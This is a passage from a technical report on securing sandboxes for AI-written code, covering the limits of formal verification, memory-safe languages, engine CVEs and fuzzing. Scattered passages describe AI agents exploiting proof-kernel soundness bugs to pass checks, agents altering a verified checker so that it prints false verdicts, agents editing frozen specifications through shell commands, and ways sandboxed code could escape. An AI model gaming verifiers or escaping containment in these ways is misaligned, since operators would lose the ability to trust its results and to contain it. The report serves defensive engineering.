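Another bug in Verdi's shim let a client hide a second command inside a request. The toy mediator could fail in a similar way if its shim passed only part of a file name to the proved code and then opened the file under the full name. The proved code would decide correctly about the partial name, but it would never have checked the name the shim used to open the file.

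The last row of the table is the most encouraging, because Fonseca and colleagues searched for more than eight months and looked specifically for protocol bugs, which are common even in mature unverified systems. But they excluded the operating system, the core of the verifier and the hardware, so the table can't show that those are safer than the shim.

lean-zip is a compression program that ten AI agents wrote and proved in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant. According to kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the proofs cover compression and decompression but not the code that reads an archive's headers. That code used the file size given in a header without checking it, so a tiny archive could make the program run out of memory and crash.

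*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports thirteen vulnerabilities in two cryptographic libraries, libcrux and hpke-rs. The company Cryspen maintains libcrux and has verified many of its core modules. Nine of the vulnerabilities were in unverified code, and one of them caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal.

*The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026), by Cryspen's co-founder, discusses HACL*, an older verified library that Firefox and Linux use. The library has 135,000 lines of code generated from a verified source, plus 1,800 lines of C stubs. Over nine years, users found bugs in the stubs more often than anyone found them in the specifications.

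Edge code is usually short, so a builder can test it heavily. Fonseca and colleagues built a toolkit that tests only the unproved parts, mainly where they meet the proved ones, and it detects 13 of the 16 bugs they found.

### The specification

Kobeissi's other four findings were in libcrux's specifications and proofs. Three concern ML-KEM, a method for agreeing on secret keys: a wrong constant, a missing mathematical step, and a false proof about converting data to bytes. The fourth concerns ML-DSA, a signature method. A wrong description of multiplication made the proofs about code for certain Intel instructions unsound, so they guaranteed nothing.

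Code can be right even if its specification is wrong. But if a proof appears to show that code meets a wrong specification, either the code has the same mistake or the proof never properly connected the code to the specification. In both cases, the proof gives no reason to trust the code.

In Cryspen's published reply, which came before these findings, Bhargavan wrote on 12 February 2026 that nobody had found a bug in libcrux's verified code. He acknowledged two bugs in unverified parts, one of which he had introduced himself, and two specification errors in HACL* over its lifetime. Kobeissi's firm, Symbolic Software, answered the same day with *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026), whose title refers to Cryspen as CE Labs. A week later, the firm added the multiplication error to *Even More Bugs in Cryspen’s libcrux* (2026).

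The two sides also argued about conduct. Symbolic Software complained that Cryspen had blocked its account and closed its proposed fixes. In its *Security Policy*, Cryspen now promises a security advisory for every release that fixes bugs, starting in February 2026. Bhargavan later told The Register that "we did not do great with these advisories", according to flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*.

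A specification can also be correct but too weak. One of lean-zip's main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any data under one gigabyte returns the original. Two functions that return their input unchanged would also satisfy this theorem. It doesn't restrict what the decompressor does with a file the compressor didn't produce, such as a hostile archive.

Only a person can judge whether a specification expresses what the operator wants. If it doesn't, the mistake rarely shows by itself, because the program still does what the specification requires.

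### Compilers and verifiers

For *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues spent three years testing compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. They reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested sometimes crashed and sometimes silently produced a wrong program from valid source code.

One of the compilers Csmith tested was CompCert, whose developers have proved that most of its translation steps preserve a program's meaning. Csmith found bugs in CompCert's unverified front end but, as kirancodes.me notes, found none in the verified optimisation passes. By early 2011, CompCert's development version was the only compiler tested in which Csmith could not find a wrong translation. The Csmith study, quoted in Nexus Decode's *A Clever Way to Find Compiler Bugs* (2019), describes about six CPU-years of testing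 on CompCert.

Verifiers can have bugs. Lean's kernel, a relatively small program, checks every proof. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, produced with AI assistance. Brossard (2026), in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, reports that the kernel accepted the disproof and listed no extra assumptions. Nanoda, an independently written checker, also accepted it. The kernel had not checked one part of an unusual kind of definition, which made it possible to prove any statement.

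The maintainers had a fix ready an hour after the report. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, described the fault as an implementation bug rather than a flaw in Lean's theory, according to excerpts in skybrian-links' *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Fooling both checkers required two unrelated bugs, and the one in Nanoda had been disclosed and fixed a week earlier. Lean (2026) released a patched version the same day and promised to invest in more independent checkers.

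A second checker helps only if it doesn't have the same bug. In August, Lean's maintainers fixed another kernel bug that had let through a false proof, which Nanoda had also accepted (Lean, 2026). They believe that a third checker, lean4lean, did not have the August bug, but it did have the July one because its developers had copied that part of the kernel's design. Catching both false proofs would therefore have required an up-to-date Nanoda for the July one and lean4lean for the August one.

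Someone writing a proof in good faith is unlikely to rely on such a bug, since the July bug could be reached only by sending a malformed definition straight to the kernel. The danger is greater when an AI agent writes the proof and gets credit for passing the check. Brossard quotes de Moura as saying that "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels." Switching proof assistants does not remove the problem. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* points out that people have found such bugs in Isabelle, which checks the proofs of seL4 and AWS's isolation engine.

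Some proofs require trust in a compiler because of how they are written. In Lean, a proof can run compiled code instead of having the kernel check each step. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a text function whose compiled version and logical definition gave different results for an extreme input. A proof that ran the compiled version could use this contradiction to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. Lean's maintainers fixed a memory error in about three hours and the remaining mismatch in five days.

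The shortcut appeared in Lean's list of the proof's assumptions, so the second step of the inventory would have revealed it. The Collatz proof's list, however, was clean. A builder should ask for the list but can't rely on it to expose a fault in the checker that prints it.

### Checkers written by AI agents

Verifiers such as Dafny and Verus rely on z3, a solver that searches for an input that would break the stated property. If z3 returns "unsatisfiable", meaning that no such input exists, the verifier accepts the program. The output looks the same when that result is wrong. Philipp found that z3 returned "unsatisfiable" for some formulas that did have solutions, although none of these cases can arise from the queries that the study certified.

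To avoid trusting the solver, Philipp requires it to supply a certificate with each answer, and accepts the answer only if a verified checker approves the certificate. AI agents, mostly Claude Opus 5.5, wrote all the code and proofs, and a human reviewed only the specifications. For most kinds of certificate, the agents built two checkers, one in Isabelle and one in Rust. The checkers certified all 3,726 solver answers needed to verify 20 Rust packages. Those packages were Philipp's own examples and the checkers themselves, so the result can't be used to predict what share of answers the checkers would certify for other programs.

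The agents wrote about 132,000 lines of Isabelle and verified Rust. The manifest still leaves the following on trust:

- Isabelle's kernel and code generator
- the compilers
- the front end of Verus, which translates Rust into logic
- several parsers that read the input files, which no human reviewed
- the code that prints the verdict
- about 5,000 lines of specifications

The Verus front end is a risk, since Philipp knows of three bugs in it that let a false statement pass. The study also excludes attacks on the hardware and operating system.

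#### What the agents' tests missed

Part of the system confirms that Verus has translated each query correctly. Before Philipp froze the specification of this part, independent agents reviewed it six times. Four of the reviews found faults, although the agents' own validation had passed completely every time.

The fourth review produced a working attack. Two trusted programs read the same query, one to validate the translation and the other to check the certificate. They split a specially crafted name differently, so each check passed on a different reading of the query, and the system accepted a false claim.

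A reviewer planted 18 faults in the parser for one kind of query, and the agents' tests missed 15 of them. One of the missed faults made the parser confuse "greater than" with "greater than or equal", much like the slip that gives the toy mediator an extra step. The agents then added 101 tests, which catch all 18 faults.

The reviewing agents were "independent" only in the sense that they did not see one another's output. They all used models from one family, so they may miss the same errors.

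#### How a verified checker can print a wrong verdict

A checker's proof covers its decision, but some code still has to report that decision correctly. In an early version, a planted fault swapped the calls that end the program after acceptance and rejection. Verus accepted the altered program, which printed "verified" for every certificate it rejected.

The agents then proved that the program can reach the accepting call only if the claim holds. Verus does not verify the code inside that call, which prints text on the screen, so that code still had to be trusted. In a later test, an attacking agent changed it so that a setting outside the program could replace the printed verdict. The altered checker passed verification and all its tests. It could print "verified" for a rejected proof, although its exit code still signalled failure.

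Philipp's system now rejects any change to the files that contain the printing code. The toy mediator needs similar protection, because a proved function can return "refuse" while the shim opens the file anyway.

A checker can also approve a valid proof of the wrong problem. Philipp describes a new solver, Sundance, that ignored commands to withdraw earlier assumptions and then produced a correct proof about a different problem from the one it was given. The checker has to read the original input itself and confirm that the proof refers to it.

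### The operating system and runtime

A Claude agent fuzzed lean-zip for about 19 hours, with nearly 106 million runs. It found no memory errors in the program's own code, but it found one in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that the language adds to every program, for example to manage memory. When a program asked for an enormous block of memory, the calculated size exceeded the largest number the runtime could store and wrapped round to a small one. The runtime reserved a few bytes and then tried to read far more data into them.

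The flaw affected every version of Lean up to then, and every Lean proof assumes that the runtime is correct (kirancodes.me). A fix on 14 April made such requests end in an out-of-memory error and added checks to similar calculations (Lean, 2026).

Runtime bugs can also affect the verifier, because Lean's kernel runs on the same runtime. One of the fixes Lean released in August was for a counter that could overflow on machines with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory. The resulting memory corruption could lead the kernel to accept a false proof. Checkers that did not use Lean's runtime were not affected.

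For a sandbox, the proof also leaves the host kernel, the engine and any proxies on trust. Some failures will appear as crashes. If the dangerous ones are visible at all, they appear as an effect outside the sandbox with no matching entry in the mediator's log.

### Timing and hardware faults

The toy model lists events in order but has no clock. Two runs with the same requests are therefore identical in the model, even if the code pauses for different lengths between requests. The code could encode data in these pauses, using a short pause for 0 and a long one for 1. If the proxy forwards each request as it arrives, the operator of the package registry could read the message. With N = 1,000, a run of 1,000 downloads has 999 pauses, enough to send about 125 bytes, or several passwords. The policy would still hold, because every message went to the proxy.

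A timing channel leaks information through how long something takes. Programs can create one by accident. If cryptographic code branches on one bit of a key, someone who measures its running time may learn that bit. Programmers avoid this by writing code whose timing does not depend on secrets.

Bhargavan documents how this protection can fail in libcrux. An optimising compiler may turn code written without branches back into code with branches. Both versions compute the same result, so a proof of functional correctness holds for both. Cryspen does not prove that the compiled library resists side-channel leaks, and asks users concerned about them to get in touch first.

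The proof also assumes that memory keeps the values a program stores, and hardware faults break that assumption. Radiation or a worn chip can flip a bit. In a Rowhammer attack, a program flips bits on purpose by repeatedly accessing neighbouring memory cells. Suppose N is 1,000 and the mediator has counted 1,000 steps. If the bit worth 512 flips, the count falls to 488, and the mediator allows another 512 requests. No row of the model's table describes that change, so the proof does not cover it.

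Error-correcting memory repairs many such faults. Under the proof's invariant, n should always equal the number of logged effects, so an operator can also check for faults by keeping the log on another machine and comparing the two numbers.

### What the bugs are evidence of

The bugs in shims, parsers and runtimes were all outside what the proofs covered, so none of them contradicts a theorem. Long searches of the proved code in the three distributed systems and CompCert found no bugs. This is good evidence that proofs remove bugs from the code they cover, though the searches may have missed some.

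lean-zip is weaker evidence than it looks. The fuzzing looked for crashes and memory errors, and Lean's type system prevents most memory errors even in code without theorems. The result therefore reveals little about what the theorems themselves contributed.

The false proof in libcrux and the Lean kernel bugs belong in a separate group because the proof or its checker was at fault. These cases show that "the verifier accepted it" is a claim about a particular version of a program and that this claim needs checking like any other, but they do not show that valid proofs fail.

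### The example mediator's inventory

The last heading is deployment, where verified systems fail when nobody confirms that the proof's conditions apply. One of the libcrux bugs that Bhargavan acknowledged was in fallback code that never ran on his test machines but did run on other people's. Philipp's translation validator withstood every planted attack, but at first nothing forced anyone to run it. His system also blocked agents from changing frozen specifications with their editing tools but not with shell commands, which is another case of incomplete mediation.

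The inventory below is for a mediator whose decision logic is generated from Dafny and which opens files through a single kernel call, as recommended earlier. The engine gives the untrusted code only one channel, which leads to the mediator.

| Entry | Left on trust | Who checks it | How a failure would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | The three rules express what the operator wants | The operator, using example runs for each rule | Usually not at all, since the log contains only allowed requests |
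| Edge code | The request parser and the call that opens files | A reviewer who did not write it, and tests with split, repeated and misleading requests | The file opened differs from the file requested |
| Compiler and verifier | Dafny, z3 and the translation to Python | The builder, by repeating the differential tests after each upgrade | The program and the model give different answers |
| Operating system and runtime | Host kernel, engine, Python interpreter and package proxy | Their maintainers, with the operator responsible for installing patches | A crash, or an outside effect that the log lacks |
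| Hardware | Memory keeps n, and the processor isolates programs | The manufacturer, and the operator through error-correcting memory and a separate log | n differs from the number of logged effects; a timing leak leaves no sign |
| Deployment | The right folder and N, one request at a time, and no other way out | An automatic comparison of the live settings with the model after every change | A test request that should fail succeeds |

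The operating system and runtime entry covers far more code than the other entries combined. Nobody building this sandbox will prove a Linux kernel or a package proxy correct, so the builder has to make bugs in that code rarer, find them early and limit the damage they can do.

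## What memory-safe languages remove and what they leave

Developers can reduce bugs in unproved code by choosing a language that rules out some kinds. In C and C++, programmers have to keep every memory access within bounds themselves. Rust and Go do most of this automatically. Firecracker is written in Rust, and gVisor is written in Go.

Neither language checks whether a program does what its operator wants. A mediator that tests n ≤ N instead of n < N, or that opens the wrong file, compiles in both.

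### How a guest's input can take over an engine

A microVM's guest sends its disk and network requests through queues in shared memory. The guest chooses many of the numbers in those queues, such as sizes and positions, and the engine uses them to work out which memory to read or write.

An out-of-bounds access is a read or write beyond the end of an object. QEMU is written in C, and its patch note *virtio* for CVE-2026-50626 describes one such access. QEMU reserved memory for a default number of queue entries but accepted a larger number from the guest, which could then cause reads and writes past the end of the reserved memory. The patch rejects any number above the default.

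Out-of-bounds reads can reveal secrets or the layout of the engine's memory. Writes are more dangerous, because programs store data near the addresses of functions they will call later. A guest that replaces one of those addresses may be able to choose which instructions the engine executes next, and so act on the host with the engine's rights. Defences such as placing code at random addresses make this harder but not impossible.

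A use-after-free happens when a program frees a piece of memory and later follows an old pointer to it. By then the memory may hold something else, possibly data the guest supplied. The program still treats it as the old object, so the guest may control sizes and addresses that the engine had set.

In both cases, the guest can escape even if the mediator works perfectly, because the engine's own calls to the host don't pass through the mediator.

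### How Rust and Go prevent these errors

Both languages store an array's length with the array and check each index against it, unless the compiler can tell that the index is in range. An index beyond the end normally stops the program instead of reading or writing neighbouring memory. A guest may still be able to crash its own engine this way, but that is usually much less serious than taking it over.

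Go prevents use after free with a garbage collector, which reclaims memory only once no pointer leads to it. The collector uses some processing time and memory. Memory errors are still possible if two threads access the same variable without a lock and one of them changes it, because the other may read the address of one array together with the length of another.

Rust has no garbage collector. Each value has one owner, and the program frees the value when the owner goes out of use. The compiler rejects any program in which a reference might outlive the value it refers to, such as this one:

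```rust
let first;
{
    let queue = vec![1, 2, 3];
    first = &queue[0];
}
println!("{}", first);
```

The program frees `queue` at the inner closing brace, so `first` would refer to freed memory on the last line. Rust also prevents one part of a program from changing a value while another part holds a reference to it, which closes Go's gap.

Some correct programs can't satisfy these rules. A virtual machine monitor shares memory with a guest that the compiler can't analyze, and it must call the host kernel, whose interface consists of plain numbers and addresses. Rust provides `unsafe` blocks for such work. In these blocks, a programmer may follow a raw pointer, whose validity the compiler does not check, or call functions written in other languages. The compiler's other checks still apply.

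An unsafe block often relies on a value from ordinary code, such as the size of a queue. If the ordinary code computes that size wrongly, the unsafe block may write out of bounds even if its own code looks correct. Reviewers therefore have to read more than the unsafe block. It is good practice to put each unsafe block inside a small function that checks everything the block relies on.

### Android's figures by language

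The largest recent body of evidence comes from Android, Google's operating system for phones. Android's documentation describes memory-safety bugs as the top contributor to its security vulnerabilities since the first release. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that their share of vulnerabilities fell below 20 per cent in 2025 for the first time. The figure covers Google's own and third-party code in C, C++, Java, Kotlin and Rust. Vander Stoep published it in November, before the year ended, but expects it to change little because Android normally patches vulnerabilities within 90 days.

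Vander Stoep reports that Google had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines. The historical rate for Android's C and C++ is about 1,000 per million lines. He calls this a more than 1,000-fold reduction.

One find is too few to estimate a rate precisely. If finds occur at random, one in 5 million lines is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.1 per million, the upper end of a 95 per cent interval. Even that rate would be about 900 times lower than the figure for C and C++. Researchers have had longer to search the old code, and the Rust code may do different jobs. Both factors could exaggerate the difference, but they are very unlikely to do so several hundredfold.

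About 4 per cent of Android's Rust, or roughly 200,000 lines, is in unsafe blocks. If those lines were as faulty as C, they should contain about 200 vulnerabilities. Google's data show fewer, which contradicts the common suspicion that unsafe Rust is at least as dangerous as C. Vander Stoep isn't sure why unsafe Rust is safer, but suggests that the checks Rust still applies in unsafe blocks, the small wrapper functions and closer review all contribute.

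#### New code and old code

Google concentrates on preventing vulnerabilities in new code, reasoning that repairs gradually remove bugs from old code, so the total falls if new code adds few. With C++, each new feature adds memory bugs while developers are still repairing the old ones. In the first three quarters of 2025, Google's Android developers added slightly more lines of Rust than of C++, after subtracting deleted lines.

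A sandbox builder can follow the same strategy by using a memory-safe language for new components first. Old code that reads hostile input directly, such as the code for an emulated disk, may still be worth rewriting.

Rust may also reduce faults other than memory bugs. Google compared Rust and C++ changes of similar size, written by overlapping groups of its developers. Among medium and large changes, developers rolled back Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones. Rust changes also needed about 20 per cent fewer revisions and spent 25 per cent less time in review. The lower rollback rate is encouraging because teams roll back changes for many reasons besides memory bugs, but Google did not assign the tasks at random, and the rate does not measure security.

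#### The one near-miss

The single Rust vulnerability was an out-of-bounds write in unsafe code in CrabbyAVIF, an image library. It never reached a public release. The Hacker News (2025) reports that it could have let an attacker run code remotely.

Android's memory allocator, Scudo, would have prevented that. It surrounds large blocks of memory with guard pages, which no program may access, so the overflow caused a crash instead of silently changing other data. The crash also helped Google find the bug, although the crash reports did not at first identify an overflow as the cause. An engine that contains unsafe code can also use such an allocator.

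### Eleven vulnerabilities in four engines

Andronchik and Lokhmakov collected the CVEs that appeared for five engines between 20 May 2024 and 20 May 2026. They found eleven across Firecracker, gVisor, the container runtime runc, and the virtual machine monitor Cloud Hypervisor, and none in libkrun. All four affected engines are written in Rust or Go, so the list contains flaws that these languages did not prevent.

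| Engine and language | CVE | What went wrong | Kind of fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firecracker, Rust | CVE-2026-5747 | Out-of-bounds write in device code | Memory corruption |
| Firecracker, Rust | CVE-2026-1386 | The jailer followed a symbolic link | File handling |
| Cloud Hypervisor, Rust | CVE-2026-45782 | Use after free in the disk device | Memory corruption |
| Cloud Hypervisor, Rust | CVE-2026-27211 | A disk image's reference to another file exposed host data | Design and configuration |
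| gVisor, Go | CVE-2025-2713 | Wrong handling of privileges attached to program files | Permission logic |
| gVisor, Go | CVE-2024-10603 | Predictable network port numbers | Weak randomness |
| gVisor, Go | CVE-2024-10026 | Weak hashing and small random seeds | Weak randomness |
| runc, Go | CVE-2025-31133 | A file changed while runc was hiding sensitive paths | File handling, race |
| runc, Go | CVE-2025-52565 | A file changed while runc was setting up the console | File handling, race |
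| runc, Go | CVE-2025-52881 | Redirected writes to kernel control files | File handling, race |
| runc, Go | CVE-2024-45310 | A file-system trick with a limited effect on the host | File handling |

The rows include two cases of memory corruption, five faults in file handling, two of weak randomness, one of permission logic, and one of design and configuration. This report assigns these causes from the descriptions, because Andronchik and Lokhmakov sort the CVEs by effect. They count seven as escapes or potential escapes, of which two are memory corruption and five are file handling. The causes are less certain for the three gVisor flaws, and for CVE-2026-27211 and CVE-2024-45310, because their descriptions are brief.

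Both memory bugs are in Rust programs, in code for VirtIO devices. NIST (2026), which runs the National Vulnerability Database, describes the one in Cloud Hypervisor as a flaw that a guest can trigger through its disk requests. Memory corruption is rare in this list, but both bugs have high severity scores, 8.7 and 8.9 out of 10.

The list can't show how many memory bugs Rust and Go prevented, because prevented bugs have no CVEs. Among the remaining bugs, a design-level or code-level proof would normally miss the two randomness flaws, because a predictable port number is still valid. The specification would need a separate requirement that an outsider can't guess the number.

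#### Firecracker's out-of-bounds write

Firecracker presents its devices to the guest through plain memory addresses by default, but it can also emulate PCI, the standard connection for devices in ordinary computers. CVE-2026-5747 affected only the PCI option.

Each device queue has registers that configure it. According to AWS's security bulletin, a guest user with root privileges could change these registers after the device was active. The engine then wrote outside the proper memory. NIST classifies the weaknesses as an out-of-bounds write and a division by zero. As with the file swap in the earlier example, the guest could change something the engine had already accepted.

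The guest could crash Firecracker and might have been able to run code on the host. Running code on the host also required other conditions, such as a custom guest kernel or particular snapshot settings. Requiring root access inside the guest is a weak barrier, since the operator should treat the whole guest as hostile. Anthropic reported the flaw, and Amazon said it affected no AWS service.

In Rust, an out-of-bounds write normally requires unsafe code somewhere, so the compiler's guarantee did not cover this case. A proof of the mediator's design would not have covered it either, because such a proof assumes that the engine isolates the guest. A code-level proof of memory safety for the PCI code would have covered it if the proof allowed the guest to change the registers at any moment. The published Kani harness for VirtIO queues fixes the queue size at 256 entries, so it could not have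 checked what happens when a guest changes the size.

#### Firecracker's symbolic-link flaw

CVE-2026-1386 was in the jailer, Firecracker's outer wrapper. At start-up, the jailer writes files into a prepared folder. According to Red Hat, a host user with write access to that folder could place a symbolic link there. If the jailer ran as root, it followed the link and could overwrite any file on the host.

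Rust's checks did not apply, because writing to the wrong file involves no invalid memory access. The attacker also had to be a user on the host, not the guest. Andronchik and Lokhmakov classify the flaw as an escape, but code confined to the microVM could exploit it only if it had some other way to write to the jailer's folder. AWS said its own services were unaffected because they restrict access to that folder, and it advised operators who could not upgrade to restrict access too.

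A proof of memory safety alone would have missed this problem. A design-level proof could have exposed it if the model had included other users of the host and their access to the folder. The designer would then have had to forbid that access or make the jailer refuse links. A code-level proof could also have covered it if the specification had required the jailer to write only inside its own folder and the proof had assumed that others could change the file system.

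The official descriptions place both Firecracker flaws in Firecracker's own programs, although Andronchik and Lokhmakov attribute them to parts of the kernel that its system-call filter still allows. A stricter filter would not have removed either bug from those programs, but it can limit what a guest does after taking over the engine.

#### The runc flaws of November 2025

runc is the program that sets up Linux containers for Docker and many other tools. It runs with high privileges and prepares a file system whose contents an attacker may control. Sarai (2025), in *runc container breakouts via procfs writes*, describes three flaws in this preparation. All three involve /proc, a folder through which the Linux kernel exposes information and accepts settings:

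- CVE-2025-31133: runc hides sensitive files in /proc by mounting a harmless device file over them. It took this file from the container, where an attacker could replace it with a link. runc then made the link's target writable instead of hiding anything. If the harmless file was missing, runc ignored the error and left the sensitive files visible.
- CVE-2025-52565: the same kind of replacement was possible while runc connected the container's console.
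- CVE-2025-52881: runc applies security labels and kernel settings by writing to files in /proc. An attacker could redirect those writes to other files there, which could cancel the labels or crash the host.

Each flaw could let a container take control of its host. The third was a more elaborate version of a flaw from 2019. The fix for that earlier flaw only checked that the target was a real /proc file, so a different /proc file could pass the check. Ubuntu's *USN-7851-1* (2025) likewise attributes the third flaw to an incomplete fix. Sarai and his colleagues knew that such an attack was possible and were working on a fuller fix when others reported it.

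The attacks require a container with a specially chosen mount configuration. AI-written code that starts inside a container with fixed settings can't choose that configuration, but an agent that builds its own container images can, because the build instructions may include mounts.

Sarai calls the errors "very easy-to-make logic flaws" and reports similar ones in two other runtimes, youki and crun. runc is written in Go, youki in Rust and crun in C, so the choice of language made little difference here.

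A proof of the mediator would not have covered these flaws if it assumed that runc builds the container correctly. A proof of runc's set-up procedure, whether of its design or its code, could have covered them if it assumed that an attacker could replace any file in the container between two steps. If it assumed that the files don't change between steps, the proof could succeed and the flaws would remain.

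The repair took more than 20 patches and relied partly on openat2, the system call recommended earlier for the toy mediator. If another process renames or mounts something during certain lookups, openat2 fails and the program has to try again. runc first tried up to 32 times, but about 3 per cent of cases still failed in Sarai's worst test. Allowing more attempts and adding a time limit fixed this. A mediator that uses openat2 needs similar retry limits, and should refuse the request when the attempts run out.

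### Why the counts do not rank the engines

Ranking the list by CVE count, which puts runc last with four and libkrun first with none, ignores differences in code size. runc has about 310,000 lines of Go and Firecracker about 85,000 lines of Rust. Per million lines, runc has about 13 CVEs and Firecracker about 24, which reverses their order.

The counts also depend on the study's dates. Firecracker's two CVEs appeared in January and April 2026, so a count that ended in December 2025 would have included neither. Andronchik and Lokhmakov included the Cloud Hypervisor bug because the project published its advisory in May 2026, although NIST's record dates from June, after the study's period.

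Bug counts also depend on how hard people look. runc is almost 11 years old and very widely used, so many researchers have had reason to examine it. An active search can raise an engine's count while making the engine safer, because the bugs it finds can be fixed.

libkrun is younger, at less than six years, and has attracted far less attention. Its zero could mean that it has no bugs, that nobody has searched properly, or that developers fixed bugs without requesting a CVE. Andronchik and Lokhmakov consider the second explanation most likely and leave libkrun out of their ranking. They also found no published outside study of its bugs. A buyer should treat its record as missing evidence, which calls for more checking than a short list of repaired flaws.

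The kinds of faults found in runc are more informative than their number. At least six of its CVEs since 2019 involve race conditions over files in /proc or mounts, which suggests that a similar flaw could appear again.

### The C kernel underneath

Linux is still written mostly in C, although Android's version 6.12 kernel includes Google's first production Rust driver. Andronchik and Lokhmakov count roughly 3,500 kernel CVEs in the same two years, more than 300 times as many as in the engines.

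This ratio exaggerates the difference between C and the newer languages. The kernel is far larger than any engine and contains drivers for hardware that most servers don't have. Its maintainers also assign CVEs to almost any fix that might affect security. The count keeps changing as they add old fixes, and the number for May 2025 rose from 28 to 86 within six weeks. The count also includes logic faults as well as memory bugs.

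Most kernel flaws are also out of reach from some sandboxes. Andronchik and Lokhmakov distinguish the engine classes:

| Engine class | Kernel flaws that the untrusted code can reach |
|---|---|
| Container | Any flaw in the host kernel that an ordinary program can trigger, unless a filter or setting blocks it |
| MicroVM | Flaws in the guest kernel; the host kernel is mostly out of reach until the code takes over the engine |
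| Userspace kernel | Only flaws behind the few host calls that the engine makes |

CVE-2024-50264 is a use-after-free bug in vsock, a type of connection between virtual machines and their hosts. In a container, the flaw is in the host's kernel. In a microVM, it is in the guest kernel, so exploiting it gives control of the guest but not the host. It largely does not apply to gVisor, which doesn't pass vsock connections on.

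A flaw in KVM could let a guest escape a microVM without any bug in Firecracker, because KVM is part of the host kernel and handles some of the guest's actions directly. Andronchik and Lokhmakov are therefore too optimistic when they write that, for microVMs, a host-kernel flaw leads to an escape only if the engine also has a bug.

### C code that nobody can rewrite

No sandbox builder will rewrite Linux in a memory-safe language. There are three main ways to reduce the harm from memory bugs in existing C code, and two of them depend on the processor.

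Memory tagging attaches a small number, called a tag, to each block of memory and to each pointer. The processor compares the two tags on every access and can stop the program if they differ. Arm's version gives each 16-byte block one of 16 possible tags. If the allocator always gives neighbouring objects different tags, a write that runs from one into the next causes a fault. The allocator also changes the tag when it frees memory, so an old pointer's tag usually no longer matches.

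With random tags, a wrong pointer's tag matches the memory's tag about once in 16 tries. An attacker who can restart the engine after each crash has about a 64 per cent chance of at least one match in 16 tries, so an operator should end the run after the first tag fault and investigate. Tagging usually requires few changes to the C source, so it is attractive for old code.

CHERI, a processor design from the University of Cambridge and SRI International, gives stronger protection. It replaces ordinary pointers with capabilities, each of which contains an address, the bounds of the memory the program may access through it and the permitted operations. They resemble seL4's capabilities, but the processor checks them on every access. A hidden bit marks each capability as valid, and the processor clears the bit if a program tries to forge one. An out-of-bounds access therefore fails every time,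 not just with high probability. Preventing use after free requires extra software that finds and revokes capabilities to freed memory.

CHERI's drawback is compatibility. Its pointers take up twice as much memory, and developers have to recompile their programs and change any code that treats pointers as plain numbers. CHERI also needs a special processor, which a builder who rents ordinary cloud servers can't count on.

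Compartments divide a program into parts with separate memory and few rights, so a bug in one part doesn't give an attacker control of the whole program. gVisor does this by having the Gofer open files, and Firecracker does it with the jailer. A builder could similarly give a C library that reads package files its own process with no network access. This works on ordinary hardware, but messages between the parts take time, and each part has to check what the others send.

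Compartments, unlike tagging and CHERI, can also limit logic flaws. For runc's first two flaws, Sarai recommends user namespaces that give the container's root user no root rights on the host. For the third, he recommends running runc itself without root rights, which blocks most of the redirected writes.

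## Fuzzing the trusted code and estimating what remains

Memory-safe languages prevent some bugs and compartments limit the damage from others, but someone still has to find the rest. Fuzzing, which automatically tests a program with large numbers of generated inputs, can do much of this search without a person reading every line. According to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation's *Fuzzing handbook*, Google's OSS-Fuzz service continuously fuzzes more than 1,000 open-source projects and has found more than 5,000 security issues.

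### How coverage-guided fuzzing works

The toy mediator needs a parser that turns the text of a request, such as "READ /work/sales.csv", into one of the model's actions. The design proof doesn't cover this parser. A coverage-guided fuzzer tests it in a loop:

1. The tester supplies a few valid requests, called seeds. They form the first version of the corpus, the fuzzer's collection of useful inputs.
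2. The fuzzer picks an input from the corpus and mutates it, for example by flipping bits, deleting a piece or joining parts of two requests.
3. It runs the parser on the result. Extra instructions, which the compiler has inserted, record the branches of the program that the input reaches.
4. If the input reached a branch that no earlier input had reached, the fuzzer adds it to the corpus. Otherwise it discards the input.
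5. If the parser crashes or takes too long, the fuzzer saves the input so that a developer can repeat the failure.

The fourth step makes the method much faster than random guessing. Suppose the parser checks the letters of "READ" one at a time. Guessing all four bytes at random would take about 4.3 billion tries on average. The coverage-guided fuzzer keeps an input once its first letter is right, because the parser then reaches a new branch. Each letter takes about 256 guesses, so the whole word takes about a thousand.

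Many memory errors don't cause a crash. A write just past the end of an object may only change other data. Testers therefore build the program with sanitizers, which are checks that stop it when an error occurs. AddressSanitizer, for example, puts forbidden zones around objects and reports any access to them by the program's own code. The checks slow the program down, so developers normally leave them out of released versions.

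Fuzzing is also useful for programs in Rust and Go. Aniszczyk, Korczynski and Korczynski (2022) list uncaught exceptions, time-outs and out-of-bounds accesses among the faults fuzzing is used to find in memory-safe languages. The language usually turns such a fault into a crash, which the fuzzer can detect.

The tester also has to write a harness, a small program that passes each generated input to the code under test. Aniszczyk, Korczynski and Korczynski (2025) point out that harnesses need continuing resources, since each one adds to the computing time, the corpus keeps changing, and somebody has to assess the crashes.

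### Fuzzing system calls, devices and compilers

Random bytes rarely make a useful system call. To test reading from a file, a fuzzer has to open one and then pass the number it gets back to the read call. syzkaller, Google's fuzzer for operating-system kernels, therefore generates short programs made of system calls. It follows descriptions, written in the syzlang language, that give the type of each argument and show where one call needs the result of another.

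A kernel crash stops the whole machine, so syzkaller usually runs its programs in virtual machines that it can restart. Linux also has its own sanitizers for memory errors, uninitialised data and races between threads. *KernelGPT* (2024) reports that syzkaller has found more than 5,000 bugs that kernel developers have recognised and fixed. A container operator can restrict syzkaller's programs to the system calls that the sandbox's filter allows, since those are the ones AI-written code could make.

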